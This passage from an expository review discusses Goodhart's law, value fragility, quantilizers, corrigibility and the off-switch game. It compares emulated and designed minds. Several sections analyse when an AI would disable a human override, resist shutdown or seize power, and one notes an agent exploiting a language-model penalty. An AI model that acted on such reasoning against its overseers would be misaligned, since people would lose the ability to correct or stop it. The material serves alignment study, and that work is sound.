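Most of these models start from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who wants states of the world in which a true goal G is high but can act only on a proxy M. The regulator accepts only states whose proxy score reaches a chosen threshold, and raising the threshold means optimising harder.

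Even a good proxy tends to overestimate the value of the states it is used to select. If the proxy M equals the true goal G plus random noise, the states with the highest M tend to have both a high G and positive noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. It is fairly mild, because the selected states are still better on average than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form to overcome, since an agent that reasons well about probabilities can allow for the overestimate.

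Extremal Goodhart is worse because the relationship between proxy and goal changes. People may have fitted too simple a formula to the cases they had seen, such as a straight line to data that curve beyond the observed range. Or the world may work differently past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example, in which a scoring model learns that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after the extra length stops helping.

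Suppose that *x* units of something are really worth *x* − *x*²/100, but an agent's proxy for that value is just *x*. If amounts from 0 to 10 are equally common, the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.9996, so nobody who looked only at these ordinary cases would notice a problem. If the range widens to 100, the correlation is exactly zero, and the agent would choose 100 units, which are worth nothing. If it widens to 200, the correlation is −0.89, and the agent would choose 200 units, which are worth −200. An agent limited to 50 units would choose the best amount, worth 25.

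Carlsmith turns this into a general argument for fragility. If an extreme search destroys the correlation between the proxy and true value, we should expect the state with the highest possible proxy score to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to us. He says this argument is not airtight, and that someone needs to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

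### How large the rare errors are

How well optimizing a proxy serves the goal depends partly on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and look only at the options with the highest proxy scores. They mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal.

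If the goal and the proxy's error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, very large errors are extremely rare, and optimisation stays safe until selection becomes very strict. When the error varies a tenth as much as the goal, the paper's formula implies that the proxy remains a useful guide until an agent selects more strictly than about one option in five billion trillion.

A proxy performs much worse if its error follows a power law, under which enormous errors are uncommon but still occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combine such an error with a goal that has a maximum. As selection gets stricter, the true goal first improves and then falls back to where it would have been with no selection, because the agent ends up mostly picking the options that the proxy overrates most. Their rule of thumb for such cases is that with a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, an agent should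 be no choosier than the top 14% of options, and that choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But if the goal also follows a power law, and its extremes are more common than the error's, the proxy remains excellent.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user and adjusts to the user's replies. The proxy used to choose its settings underestimated how easily the user would get hooked. Across 100,000 settings, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the one the proxy ranked highest scored 986.

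Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. When both are normal and the goal varies more, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options still fades to zero, however goal and error are related, but the expected goal keeps rising. For example, if the error is independent and has a quarter of the goal's variance, each extra unit of proxy adds about 0.8 units to the expected goal. They call this case benign, and it is a counterexample to the inference that optimising a proxy does no better than random choice once the correlation vanishes. They also construct a harmful case in which huge errors occur mainly where the goal is low, so harder optimisation drives the goal towards its minimum.

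According to these results, the typical size of a mind's errors about value is less informative than how often it makes enormous errors and whether those occur where outcomes are bad. Nobody has measured either for brain emulations, because none has been made.

### What happens to an attribute nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the kind of error Yudkowsky had in mind. In the model, the world has a fixed number of attributes, and people want more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from rising indefinitely. The designers can include only some of these attributes in the AI's goal. Each attribute has a minimum value.

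The first theorem is that if the AI settles into a final state, every attribute left out of its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the objective, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising. The AI would do this without disliking the attribute, because it has another use for the resources.

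This may do no great harm, because the floor might be comfortable. The main theorem therefore gives conditions under which human utility is certain to fall below any level you care to name:

- Compactness. For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
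- A low floor. At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on the level of utility you named, so if the floor is fixed, the loss may be limited.

Given both, the result holds for every continuous goal that rises with each mentioned attribute and ignores the rest, and for every method of optimising it. Compactness typically comes from diminishing returns, where extra amounts of an attribute matter less and less to people, or require giving up more and more of everything else. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and its designers mention two of the four. Whichever two they choose, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it started.

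The theorem covers a goal that the designers set once and never change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider people who replace the goal at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most then. If the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates, each round makes people better off until the most important attributes matter about equally. This result formalizes Grace's point that the outcome depends on how fast AI gains influence and how fast people correct it. The result also assumes that the AI lets people make the corrections.

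### Dividing a hundred units among ten components

The value lost by omitting a component also depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose a mind has 100 units of resources to divide among ten equally important components. The best division gives each component 10 units.

If total value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, the best division scores 31.6. A mind that lacks one component gives 11.1 units to each of the other nine and scores 30.0, a loss of about 5%. If total value is the geometric mean (multiply the ten amounts together and take the tenth root), the best division scores 10. The same omission reduces the score to 0, because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero.

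Suppose the mind keeps all ten components but gets their weights wrong, with five at 0.12 and five at 0.08 instead of all at 0.1. If it maximises a weighted geometric mean, it puts 12 units into each of the first five and 8 into each of the others. This allocation scores 9.8 by the true values.

| Error in the mind's values | Sum of square roots | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 10 |
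| One component missing | 30.0 | 0 |
| Ten components, wrong weights | 31.0 | 9.8 |

A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explains the difference between the columns. The geometric mean rises and falls with the sum of the logarithms of the components' amounts. The budget stops any of these logarithms from growing without limit, and each one falls without limit as its amount approaches zero, so the theorem's conditions hold. With square roots, a component contributes zero at worst, so its absence can't cause a disaster.

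Under the geometric mean, giving a component very little weight is far better than giving it none. If one component gets a thousandth of its proper weight, so that it has 0.01 units instead of 10, the score is still about 5.5. On this model, a mind that cared very slightly about boredom would produce a future worth more than half as much as the best one, while a mind that didn't care at all would produce a worthless one. This seems too generous to very small weights. A person with a thousandth of the air they need would still die, and some components of value may have similar thresholds. If so, giving a component too little weight could do as much harm as leaving it out.

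The argument for emulations relies on something like the contrast between the last two rows of the table. It assumes that designers omit components because they forget to list them, whereas a scan copies all of them with some distortion. If that is right and value behaves like a product of its components, emulations have an enormous advantage. But calculations about budgets can't support this assumption, because it concerns how scanning and training go wrong in practice. A scanner that failed to record some chemical signal might remove a motive entirely. An AI trained on millions of books that repeatedly mention every item on Frankena's list might end up with all of those values in the wrong proportions.

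### Which changes the true values notice

Wentworth's toy model of curvature describes distortion more generally. A small move away from the best possible state causes a total loss of about ½(λ₁*d*₁² + λ₂*d*₂² + …), where *d* is the distance moved in each direction and λ is the curvature in that direction.

In this model, what an agent can change matters as much as what it wants. If constraints allow the world to change only in ways that people barely care about, an agent with a wrong goal can act freely and do little harm. If the constraints allow a change that people care about a great deal, the same goal becomes harmful. For example, two of the ten components might be similar kinds of music. Shifting resources from one to the other would hardly matter, but shifting them from food to music would.

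The example with 100 units can be used to check the model. Under the geometric mean, the curvature is 0.01 in every direction that keeps the total at 100. The misweighted mind changes each of the ten amounts by 2, so the predicted loss is ½ × 0.01 × 40, or 0.2, which matches the fall from 10 to 9.8. The mind with a missing component lowers one amount by 10 and raises the other nine by about 1.1 each. For this mind, the model predicts a loss of about 0.56 and a score of 9.4, but the true score is 0.

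The model works well when values are slightly distorted but fails badly when one is deleted, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky. The argument that emulations are safe because their errors would be small relies on this kind of approximation, which is reasonable only if the emulation also stays near states where the approximation holds. A mind with enough power to remake the world might move very far from those states because of a small error.

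### All the right components and still a disaster

Misweighting did little harm above because the mind still used the right formula. Suppose instead that it keeps all ten components, with weights of 0.12 for the first five and 0.08 for the others, but adds up the weighted amounts. A unit spent on any of the first five always adds more to the total, so the mind spends everything on them. The others get nothing, so the geometric mean is 0. This mind prefers more of every component, and its weights are close to the true ones, but it doesn't recognize that the value of each component depends on the others.

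*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind, partly in response to Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only goals with attributes missing. In its model, the AI's goal rewards every attribute that people value, and may differ from theirs only in how it trades one attribute off against another. A state is efficient if nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. For any level of true value, some such AI will drive true value to that level or lower if and only if some efficient state is that bad. For example, people might train a restaurant's AI to pursue both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If serving as many meals as possible with no satisfied customers is an efficient state, then some goal that rewards both attributes has that state as its optimum.

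Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing would catch a bad goal. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible combinations. It agrees exactly with people about three of these, but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. A test that allowed one disagreement in four would pass it, and the AI would choose the crash. The researchers show that in a continuous world such a goal always exists, however rare and small the disagreements a test allows. The goal can match human values almost everywhere but have a thin spike in its score at the worst possible state.

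An AI that scores every state approximately correctly is much safer than one that does so for almost every state. If the AI's score for every state is within ε of the true value, then the state it likes best is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, because it can overrate its favourite by at most ε and underrate the best state by at most ε. Turner mentions a bound of this type for agents that act over many steps. But no finite set of tests can establish that the scores are close to the true values in every possible state. This applies to emulations too, since a copy that behaves like its original in every tested situation might still want something different in a situation that only a very powerful mind could bring about.

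Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic goals exist. They describe the goal with a spike as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural of the goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their model leaves out how training selects among the goals that pass, so they can't say how likely a bad one is. One could argue similarly that a scanning error in an emulation would be very odd if it produced a love of train crashes and changed nothing else, but nobody knows the distribution of scanning errors either.

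### How much a designer would have to say

In the extreme case, an agent has no idea which goal is right. Turner's theorem says that such an agent can never guarantee more than half of the attainable value. For example, suppose an agent reaches a fork where one road leads to apples and the other to bananas, and it can never turn back. It knows that one fruit is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. If it picks a road, it may get 0. If it flips a coin, it gets ½ on average whichever fruit is the right one, and no plan can guarantee a higher average. With ten roads and only one good fruit, the best guarantee would be a tenth.

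The bound concerns what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't show that an uncertain agent will lose half. It also has little bearing on current designed minds, because a mind trained on human writing is far from wholly ignorant of human goals. It does support Turner's broader point that a good future requires some information about human values to enter the system somewhere.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information that is for a very capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes. They count a result as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the result of an AI acting without any knowledge of the world or the goal. The lower is the result of a capable AI maximising a goal unrelated to yours. Their example of a humanoid robot illustrates why the danger comes from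 competence. A robot whose movements are chosen by an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world.

They prove that the AI's goal must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the true one. *D* measures how far the safety threshold is above the lower baseline, and *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The bound is divided by *p* because the AI may turn out to be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer needs to describe something like 1/*p* safe outcomes.

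The result depends heavily on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a lower baseline of 0.01 (including a margin for how much it varies) and *p* at one in a billion, *D* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 300 megabytes. Companies train large models on far more data than that. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that fully describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might require millions or billions of such descriptions.

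They also assume that when the AI learns the value of one outcome, it learns nothing about the value of any other. This rules out the generalisation that Grace expects from a learning system. To address this, they group outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalisation inside each cluster and none between clusters. They argue that the requirement can stay just as large, but this assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a cluster or none. That is hard to believe for a broad cluster, such as all the futures in which most people are alive and well.

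Still, this is the closest these papers come to a mathematical argument for copying brains. A detailed brain scan contains a huge amount of information, and nobody has to work out which parts of it concern values. But a large body of human writing also contains a huge amount of information. The theorem also gives only the minimum amount of information needed, and a mind can have more than enough information about human values and still want something else.

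Marklund and colleagues add a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under fairly weak conditions, some proxy goal will do better than uninformed action if the AI optimises it gently enough, however few bits the designer can send. The same was true of the agent above that could reach no further than 50.

### What the models assume about value

Of the five premises, these papers mainly support fragility, and only under certain conditions. Omitting one component of value can destroy almost all value if people cannot revise the goal, the AI optimises it thoroughly, and total value depends on that component as a product depends on one of its factors. Marklund and colleagues' work also gives some support to the specification premise, to the extent that minds generalise poorly from one outcome to another.

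The models take the complexity of human values as given. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people care about more attributes than designers can list, and there are ten components above only because ten is a convenient number. The papers don't test the copying premise, because they don't model how a mind gets its values from a brain. They also don't test stability, because the true goal stays fixed and the AI's goal changes only when people replace it.

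These models also differ from the real problem in scale. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that earlier papers on Goodhart's law, including the one by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, do not address which models would be informative about outcomes as extreme as human extinction. A recommendation system with four attributes may or may not resemble a civilisation in the relevant respects. The choice between a sum and a product is an even larger gap, because it determines whether omitting one component loses 5% of the value or all of it, and people currently base that choice on their intuitions about cases like Yudkowsky's.

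## Goals and designs that tolerate errors in values

In these models, a small error becomes a disaster when a mind pursues its goal to the limit, can always use more resources, and has a goal that nobody can change. A designer who cannot get human values exactly right might still be able to remove one of those conditions.

Carlsmith questions the usual assumption that a superintelligence will optimise to an extreme simply because it is powerful and wants something. The standard example is a machine that maximises paperclips. He points out that, besides its strange goal, this machine values each extra unit of resources as much as the last, cares about the whole future, values only one thing, and judges everything by outcomes. A real AI might lack any of these features.

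The more wrong an AI's values are, the less optimisation it takes to do harm. Even an AI that optimised only weakly for paperclips would produce little that people want. But an AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest, with a slightly odd understanding of those words, would mostly do what it should. Its errors would show only if it searched through very unusual options. Limiting how hard an AI optimises therefore protects against small errors in values much better than against large ones.

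Carlsmith raises the objection that a less optimised future is a worse one. It is worse by the standards of the mind doing the optimising, but those standards may be wrong.

### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known recipe for restraint, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, summarises it. The procedure is as follows:

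1. Take a trusted set of actions, usually the things a person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do each.
2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the AI's stated goal.
3. Keep the best fraction *q* of the set, counted by weight, and pick one of those actions at random according to the weights.

If *q* is 1, the AI just imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only among things a person might conceivably do.

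Keeping only the best fraction *q* of the trusted set makes each action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. The expected harm from the AI's choice is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from the person's. Suppose the person's actions cause an average harm of 0.001, on a scale where 1 is a catastrophe. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 then causes an expected harm of at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. It reaches that limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top one per cent, perhaps because doing the harm raises the score. If they were spread evenly through the ranking, the expected harm would stay at 0.001.

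A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would be far too high. To guarantee a chance below one in a thousand with the same *q*, the person's own actions would have to cause a catastrophe less than once in 100,000 tries.

The bound is still remarkable because it covers every kind of harm at once without anyone having to specify the harm, even if it is the loss of a component of value that the designers forgot. MIRI gives the example of an AI told to reduce cancer, which finds that it can do so by giving people some other fatal disease. Its stated goal may permit this, but people trying to cure cancer almost never do it, so the plan has very little weight in the trusted set. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains the underlying assumption that a teacher may forget to mention some failures when stating a goal, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

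Taylor also proves that no other method with the same guarantee does better at the stated goal. Any method that favours one action more strongly would do badly if that action caused a large hidden harm.

A quantilizer thus gets its unlisted values from human behaviour, much as an emulation would get them from a human brain. This makes it safer than an ordinary maximiser but limits what it can do. With *q* = 0.01, it performs roughly like the best of a hundred attempts by the same person. If only one human attempt in a trillion would cure cancer, *q* would have to be about one in a trillion, and the bound would then allow a trillion times the expected harm of a human attempt.

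*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers as an inefficient safeguard because they restrict all of an AI's planning, regardless of where the danger lies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers need some principled limit on optimisation anyway, because training never gives a system exactly the intended goal and nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful. Not knowing that point also makes the limit hard to set. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law doesn't help much, since it proves only that a gentle enough setting exists.

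The guarantee also covers only one decision. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes two decisions separately, and the harm comes from their combination, the expected harm can grow by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. One of Taylor's examples is a program that buys or sells a single share every minute. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes runs the result as software. A coin flip would produce each decision half the time, yet the whole sequence could be the code for a dangerous AI. A quantilizer could choose the whole sequence as one action, but it would then have to consider every possible sequence of a million trades.

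### Where the trusted actions come from

*Embedded Agency* describes it as an advantage of quantilizing that it can make a class of actions safe without anyone trusting each action in it, but raises the problem of where trusted distributions come from. No record of human behaviour covers every situation an AI will meet. In new situations, someone has to predict what a person would do, and the prediction may be dangerously wrong.

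Suppose there is a disastrous action that people would never take. A program that has learned to predict people can't rule the action out, so in an unfamiliar situation it might assign it a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can raise that to one in 100 without breaking its bound, because the bound allows up to 100 times the predicted probability, which was already too high.

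*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result about a related method that developers of language models use. The developers train a model to earn rewards but penalise it for behaving differently from a model that predicts human text. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour in its data. Once something unprecedented happens, an agent can follow a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward while incurring only a small penalty. The predictor has no data on how people act in that situation, so it can't rule out that they would behave that way.

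The penalty is smallest when the event and the reward both have short descriptions. The bound on the penalty does not depend directly on how much human behaviour the predictor has seen. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and that number falls extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions however much data their makers collect. They also trained an agent against the language model Mixtral-8x7B and found that it exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

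This is an argument for more accurate imitation, and so perhaps for emulation. *when to use quantilization* reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. If an AI acts freely in the world, the hidden effects of its actions might be enormously good or enormously bad. A quantilizer could then lose the good effects and keep the bad ones, and only plain imitation has any guarantee. The post recommends work on methods that imitate human reasoning, such as brain emulation, but adds that they can basically only make minds that think faster than people, not better.

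The guarantee for imitation also depends on how accurate the imitation is. A slightly inaccurate scan of a person has the same problem in unfamiliar situations as a slightly inaccurate predictor of that person.

### A mind that is easily satisfied

Carlsmith suggests that an AI might get 99% of its possible utility from a small amount of resources and want the galaxies only for the last 1%. Such an AI could have goals quite unlike ours and still leave nearly everything to us.

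Suppose a greedy mind has utility equal to the fraction of all reachable resources it controls. An easily satisfied mind gets a utility of 0.99 from the first millionth of those resources, and the remaining 0.01 gradually from the rest. People offer each mind secure control of a millionth of the resources. Either could instead try to seize everything, which gives a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

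| | Utility from accepting the offer | Chance of success needed to prefer seizing power |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy mind | 0.000001 | More than one in a million |
| Easily satisfied mind | 0.99 | More than 99% |

People could live safely alongside the second mind as long as an attempt to seize power had more than a 1% chance of failing. If success became certain, however, the mind would gain another 0.01 by seizing power, which Carlsmith notes would be reason enough to do it. It would then use most of the universe for whichever part of its values more resources could still satisfy.

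Even if a designer removed that last component, so that the mind gained nothing from resources beyond the first millionth, it could still use extra resources to protect what it has. Suppose it believes it has a 99.9% chance of keeping its millionth under human government and a 99.99% chance if it controls everything. Taking over would then slightly raise its expected utility. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that behaviour that makes maximum long-term reward nearly certain has to include extensive control over threats, including threats from people. To have no reason to take over, the mind would also need to be satisfied with a good enough chance of keeping its millionth, or object to seizing power even when doing so would make it safer.

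A fully satisfied mind leaves resources for others, but the future will be good only if they use them well. Others could tolerate such a mind even if its values were terrible, provided that nothing too awful happened in the small part of the universe it controlled. An emulation could also be easily satisfied if its original was, but people who seem content with a house and a garden have never been offered vastly more, so we don't know whether they would stay content.

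### Letting people add what the designers forgot

Designers could also accept that an AI's goals will have gaps and make sure people can correct them later. A corrigible AI is disposed to accept correction or shutdown by its overseers. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements: the AI should shut down when someone presses a button, not prevent or cause the button press, make any agents it creates corrigible, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

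If such an AI lacked boredom and began to fill a city with one repeated experience, people could stop it and add boredom to its goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about regularly updated goals assumed an AI that allows the updates, as a corrigible AI would. Turner observes that corrigibility would also be consistent with Yudkowsky's thesis. People would still steer the future through the AI, so they would provide the inheritance from human morals that the thesis requires.

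*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls corrigibility an "amoral" target because reaching it doesn't require specifying all of human value. The design ranks several objectives in strict order, so no amount of task success can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked safety objective. It gives exact corrigibility in a one-round model. For agents that act over time and create other agents, the chance of violating a safety requirement stays below a limit if errors in the learned objectives and the planning are small.

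The argument for designed minds needs this sort of error tolerance. But the theorem averages the error in the learned objectives, and Cross and colleagues' goal with a thin spike shows that the average error can be small even when the error is huge at the state an optimiser ranks highest. Developers would have to know that the average covers the situations a powerful agent would seek out.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made the bolder claim that a nearly corrigible agent will tend to become more so. On his account, an agent that mostly wants its overseers to be able to correct it will help them find its faults, including the ones that make it resist correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility a stable attractor, a state to which the system returns after small disturbances.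 If this is right, getting corrigibility mostly right is enough to get the rest.

Suppose an AI has 100 faults and helps people find 90% of those remaining in each round of correction. Ten remain after one round and one after two. But the ten that survive the first round may be the ones the AI has a motive to hide, in which case the second round finds none of them. Christiano's claim therefore holds only if the remaining faults don't interfere with correction.

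*The Veto Variable* gives a reason to worry that a mostly corrigible agent might resist correction. If an agent has a settled goal, the possibility that people will override it lowers its expected score, whatever the goal is. Suppose its plan would score 100 by its own standards, but there is a 10% chance that people will block it for a score of zero. Disabling the override would gain the agent 10 points on average, which a mostly corrigible agent would have to weigh against its wish to defer. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that the possibility of an override can instead benefit an agent that is properly uncertain about its goal, and it only conjectures that training usually produces settled goals. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's AI systems accept correction.

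There is also no agreed way to build a corrigible agent. According to *The Veto Variable*, the 2015 work by Soares and colleagues shows that designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction remains an unsolved problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method that it claims can use the AI's own predictions to turn any goal into one that accepts updates. If the method works, designers would not need an AI that already cares about what people want.

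Corrigibility is a particular problem for emulations. Chalmers expects them to inherit the wish for self-preservation, so a faithful copy of an ordinary person would probably resist being shut down. Shutting it down might also be killing someone. Designers could at least try to make a mind that doesn't object to being shut down. Designed minds might therefore be safer than copied ones in this respect, because they needn't share all our motives, which is also why they worry people.

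### Asking first

An AI that is unsure what people want may have its own reasons to let them correct it. The standard model of this is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017.

Suppose an AI thinks a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the AI asks someone who knows the answer, that person will allow the plan if it is good and block it if it is bad, for an expected value of 8. Asking is worth an extra 4, so an AI that wants what people want will leave the off switch alone.

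This depends on the overseer's judgement. If the overseer gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 8 − 12*e*. At an error rate of one third, asking is no better than acting alone, and above that rate the AI would serve people better by ignoring them. The benefit also disappears as the AI becomes more certain. An AI that is sure the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by asking, so any delay or risk of a mistaken veto is a reason not to ask.

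Uncertainty also gives an AI a reason to keep its options open. Turner's agent at the fork did not know whether apples or bananas were the good fruit, so it could guarantee only half of the attainable value. If it could wait and ask, with a penalty of 0.1, it would get 0.9. Turner suggests that an agent in doubt should preserve some of both fruits so it can still act on the answer.

Marklund and colleagues see this kind of learning as a possible way around their theorem, which covers only goals that designers fix before the AI learns about its environment. An AI that keeps learning could get feedback from people who watch it act, ask them about outcomes it is unsure of, and gather evidence from its surroundings, so designers would need to tell it less at the start. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

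Asking for help can also repair the faulty imitation described above. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action a person might take and asks the person for help with whatever probability is left over. Suppose it has two plausible models of someone, one giving a 70% chance that she will turn left and a 30% chance that she will turn right, and the other giving 50% to each. The program uses the lower figure for each action, so it turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time and asks her the remaining 20%. If one model assigns some probability to her doing something terrible and the other assigns none, the program does not do it.

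In a 2024 paper, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using this program as the standard for restraining a reward-seeking AI. They summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem with unprecedented events, but an exact version would take too much computation to run, so nobody can yet test the proposal properly.

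*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the off-switch result assumes an AI that already tries to satisfy a human's utility function, and that making such an AI is a difficult open problem. An AI that was unsure what people wanted and didn't care would have no reason to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a generalisation of the off-switch game in which private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. For example, an AI flying a plane might know that the pilot reaching for the off switch has misread the altitude. Resistance would then be in the pilot's interest, but it would look just like the resistance of an AI with bad goals.

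A system that learns human values can still miss one if none of its hypotheses includes it. *Embedded Agency* notes that Bayesian learning, which weighs hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence, offers little assurance of good choices unless the truth is among the hypotheses. Imagine a learner that considers a million possible sets of human values, none of which includes boredom. It would ask thousands of questions, become confident in the hypothesis that best fitted the answers, and then stop asking. A learner that can form new hypotheses would do better, as would one that always keeps some probability for "none of the above". But the designer must make the learner treat that remaining doubt as a reason for caution even when its best hypothesis fits very well.

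### Many imperfect minds instead of one

In all the thought experiments about a missing value, a single mind controls the whole future. Many people feel that slight errors would matter much less if power were spread among many minds, even if none had exactly the right values. Carlsmith is interested in this intuition but has not found a strong argument for it.

He considers a future shaped by many agents, each with slightly different values from yours. If they divide the universe and each optimises its own part, you may get paperclips in one galaxy, staples in the next and thumbtacks in a third, which is no better for you than paperclips everywhere. The agents might instead bargain until they behave like a single agent with merged goals, as Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents could, but those goals could be just as wrong as any other agent's.

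One hope is that, among many agents, at least one will have your values. But if value is fragile, the match has to be exact, which is unlikely even with many agents. Another hope is that rivals will stop each other from going from 90% of what they want to 99.9999%, the range where the worst divergence is supposed to happen. Carlsmith has trouble finding a convincing example of this, and points out that the most an agent can get always depends on its options. He also takes seriously the idea that agents who have to deal with each other create something healthier than they would if each controlled a separate domain, but it isn't clear to him why the result should be better by the standards of someone whose values no agent represents.

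The ten-component example from the previous section suggests when plurality might help. Suppose ten minds share the 100 units equally, and each lacks a different component. Each mind divides its 10 units equally among the nine components it cares about. If everything they produce goes into one shared world, every component receives a total of 10 units from nine minds. The world's geometric mean is then 10, the maximum score, although any one of these minds would have scored 0 alone.

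If the minds instead divide the world into ten separate regions, each region lacks one component and scores 0. The score is also 0 if all ten minds lack the same component, whether or not they divide the world. Having many minds therefore protects value only if they make different mistakes and share a world where one mind's contributions can make up for another's omissions.

Emulations may have an advantage here because they could be made from people with different upbringings, such as the thousand engineers, psychologists and businesspeople in a 2010 LessWrong proposal. AIs trained by similar methods on similar text might all have the same gap in their values. But many copies of one emulation would also lack diversity, and that outcome is quite possible because emulations would be easy to copy. Deliberately training AIs on different traditions could also give them some of the same variety.

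Sharing power also affects whether anyone tries to take all of it. Carlsmith points out that if value is fragile, an AI with slightly different values may expect a future run by humans to be worthless, just as humans may fear a future run by the AI. This gives the AI a reason to fight for control. He suggests that people could reduce this incentive by credibly committing to a future that is acceptable to the AI as well. People would have to give up little if the AI were easily satisfied and a great deal if it were greedy. The AI would also have to believe the promise, knowing that people could break it.

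### Is the smaller target easier to hit?

Each of these designs requires less than a complete account of human values, but a short specification can be fragile too. If a designer forgets to require that a corrigible AI make its successors corrigible, the AI might accept correction but build a successor that doesn't. Corrigibility would then fail because of a single omission, which is how Yudkowsky fears a good future could be lost.

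Researchers disagree about what the list should contain. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes corrigibility in the broad sense, which includes honesty and repairing broken safety measures, from the narrower problem of making agents shut down on request. One version of the narrow problem has only two requirements: the AI must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and it must not try to prevent or cause a press. The paper drops the ban on causing a press, because an AI about to bring about a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. It also applies the requirements only in specified circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request may vary.

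Those changes are sensible, but someone then also has to specify which circumstances count and what a catastrophe is. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites other researchers who want an AI to keep people informed enough to request shutdown when that would be beneficial, and to make sure that shutting down does no harm. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie could interpret "beneficial" and "harm" disastrously. An AI may therefore need a fairly good understanding of human values just to be safely corrigible.

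An AI probably needs to know less about human values if an overseer can still intervene than if it runs the universe unsupervised. It has to recognize that replacing a city with a single repeated experience is the sort of thing to ask about first, but it doesn't have to know how much novelty a good life contains in ten thousand years. AIs with many different sets of values, including ones that lack boredom, would recognize the need to ask.

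Most of these designs get the missing information from people after the AI is running, so they work only if people notice when something goes wrong. In the photograph experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, few of the men noticed that they had been handed the face they rejected. People would surely notice if a city replayed one afternoon forever, but they might not notice if each year were a little less varied than the last. In that case, they would approve every step even if the AI asked permission first.

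## Experiments on AI systems that learned values from people

The makers of today's language models trained them on human writing and then on people's judgements of the models' answers, without writing out a list of human values. So researchers can now test the specification premise by checking how much of human values the models learned this way.

### Where a language model gets its dispositions

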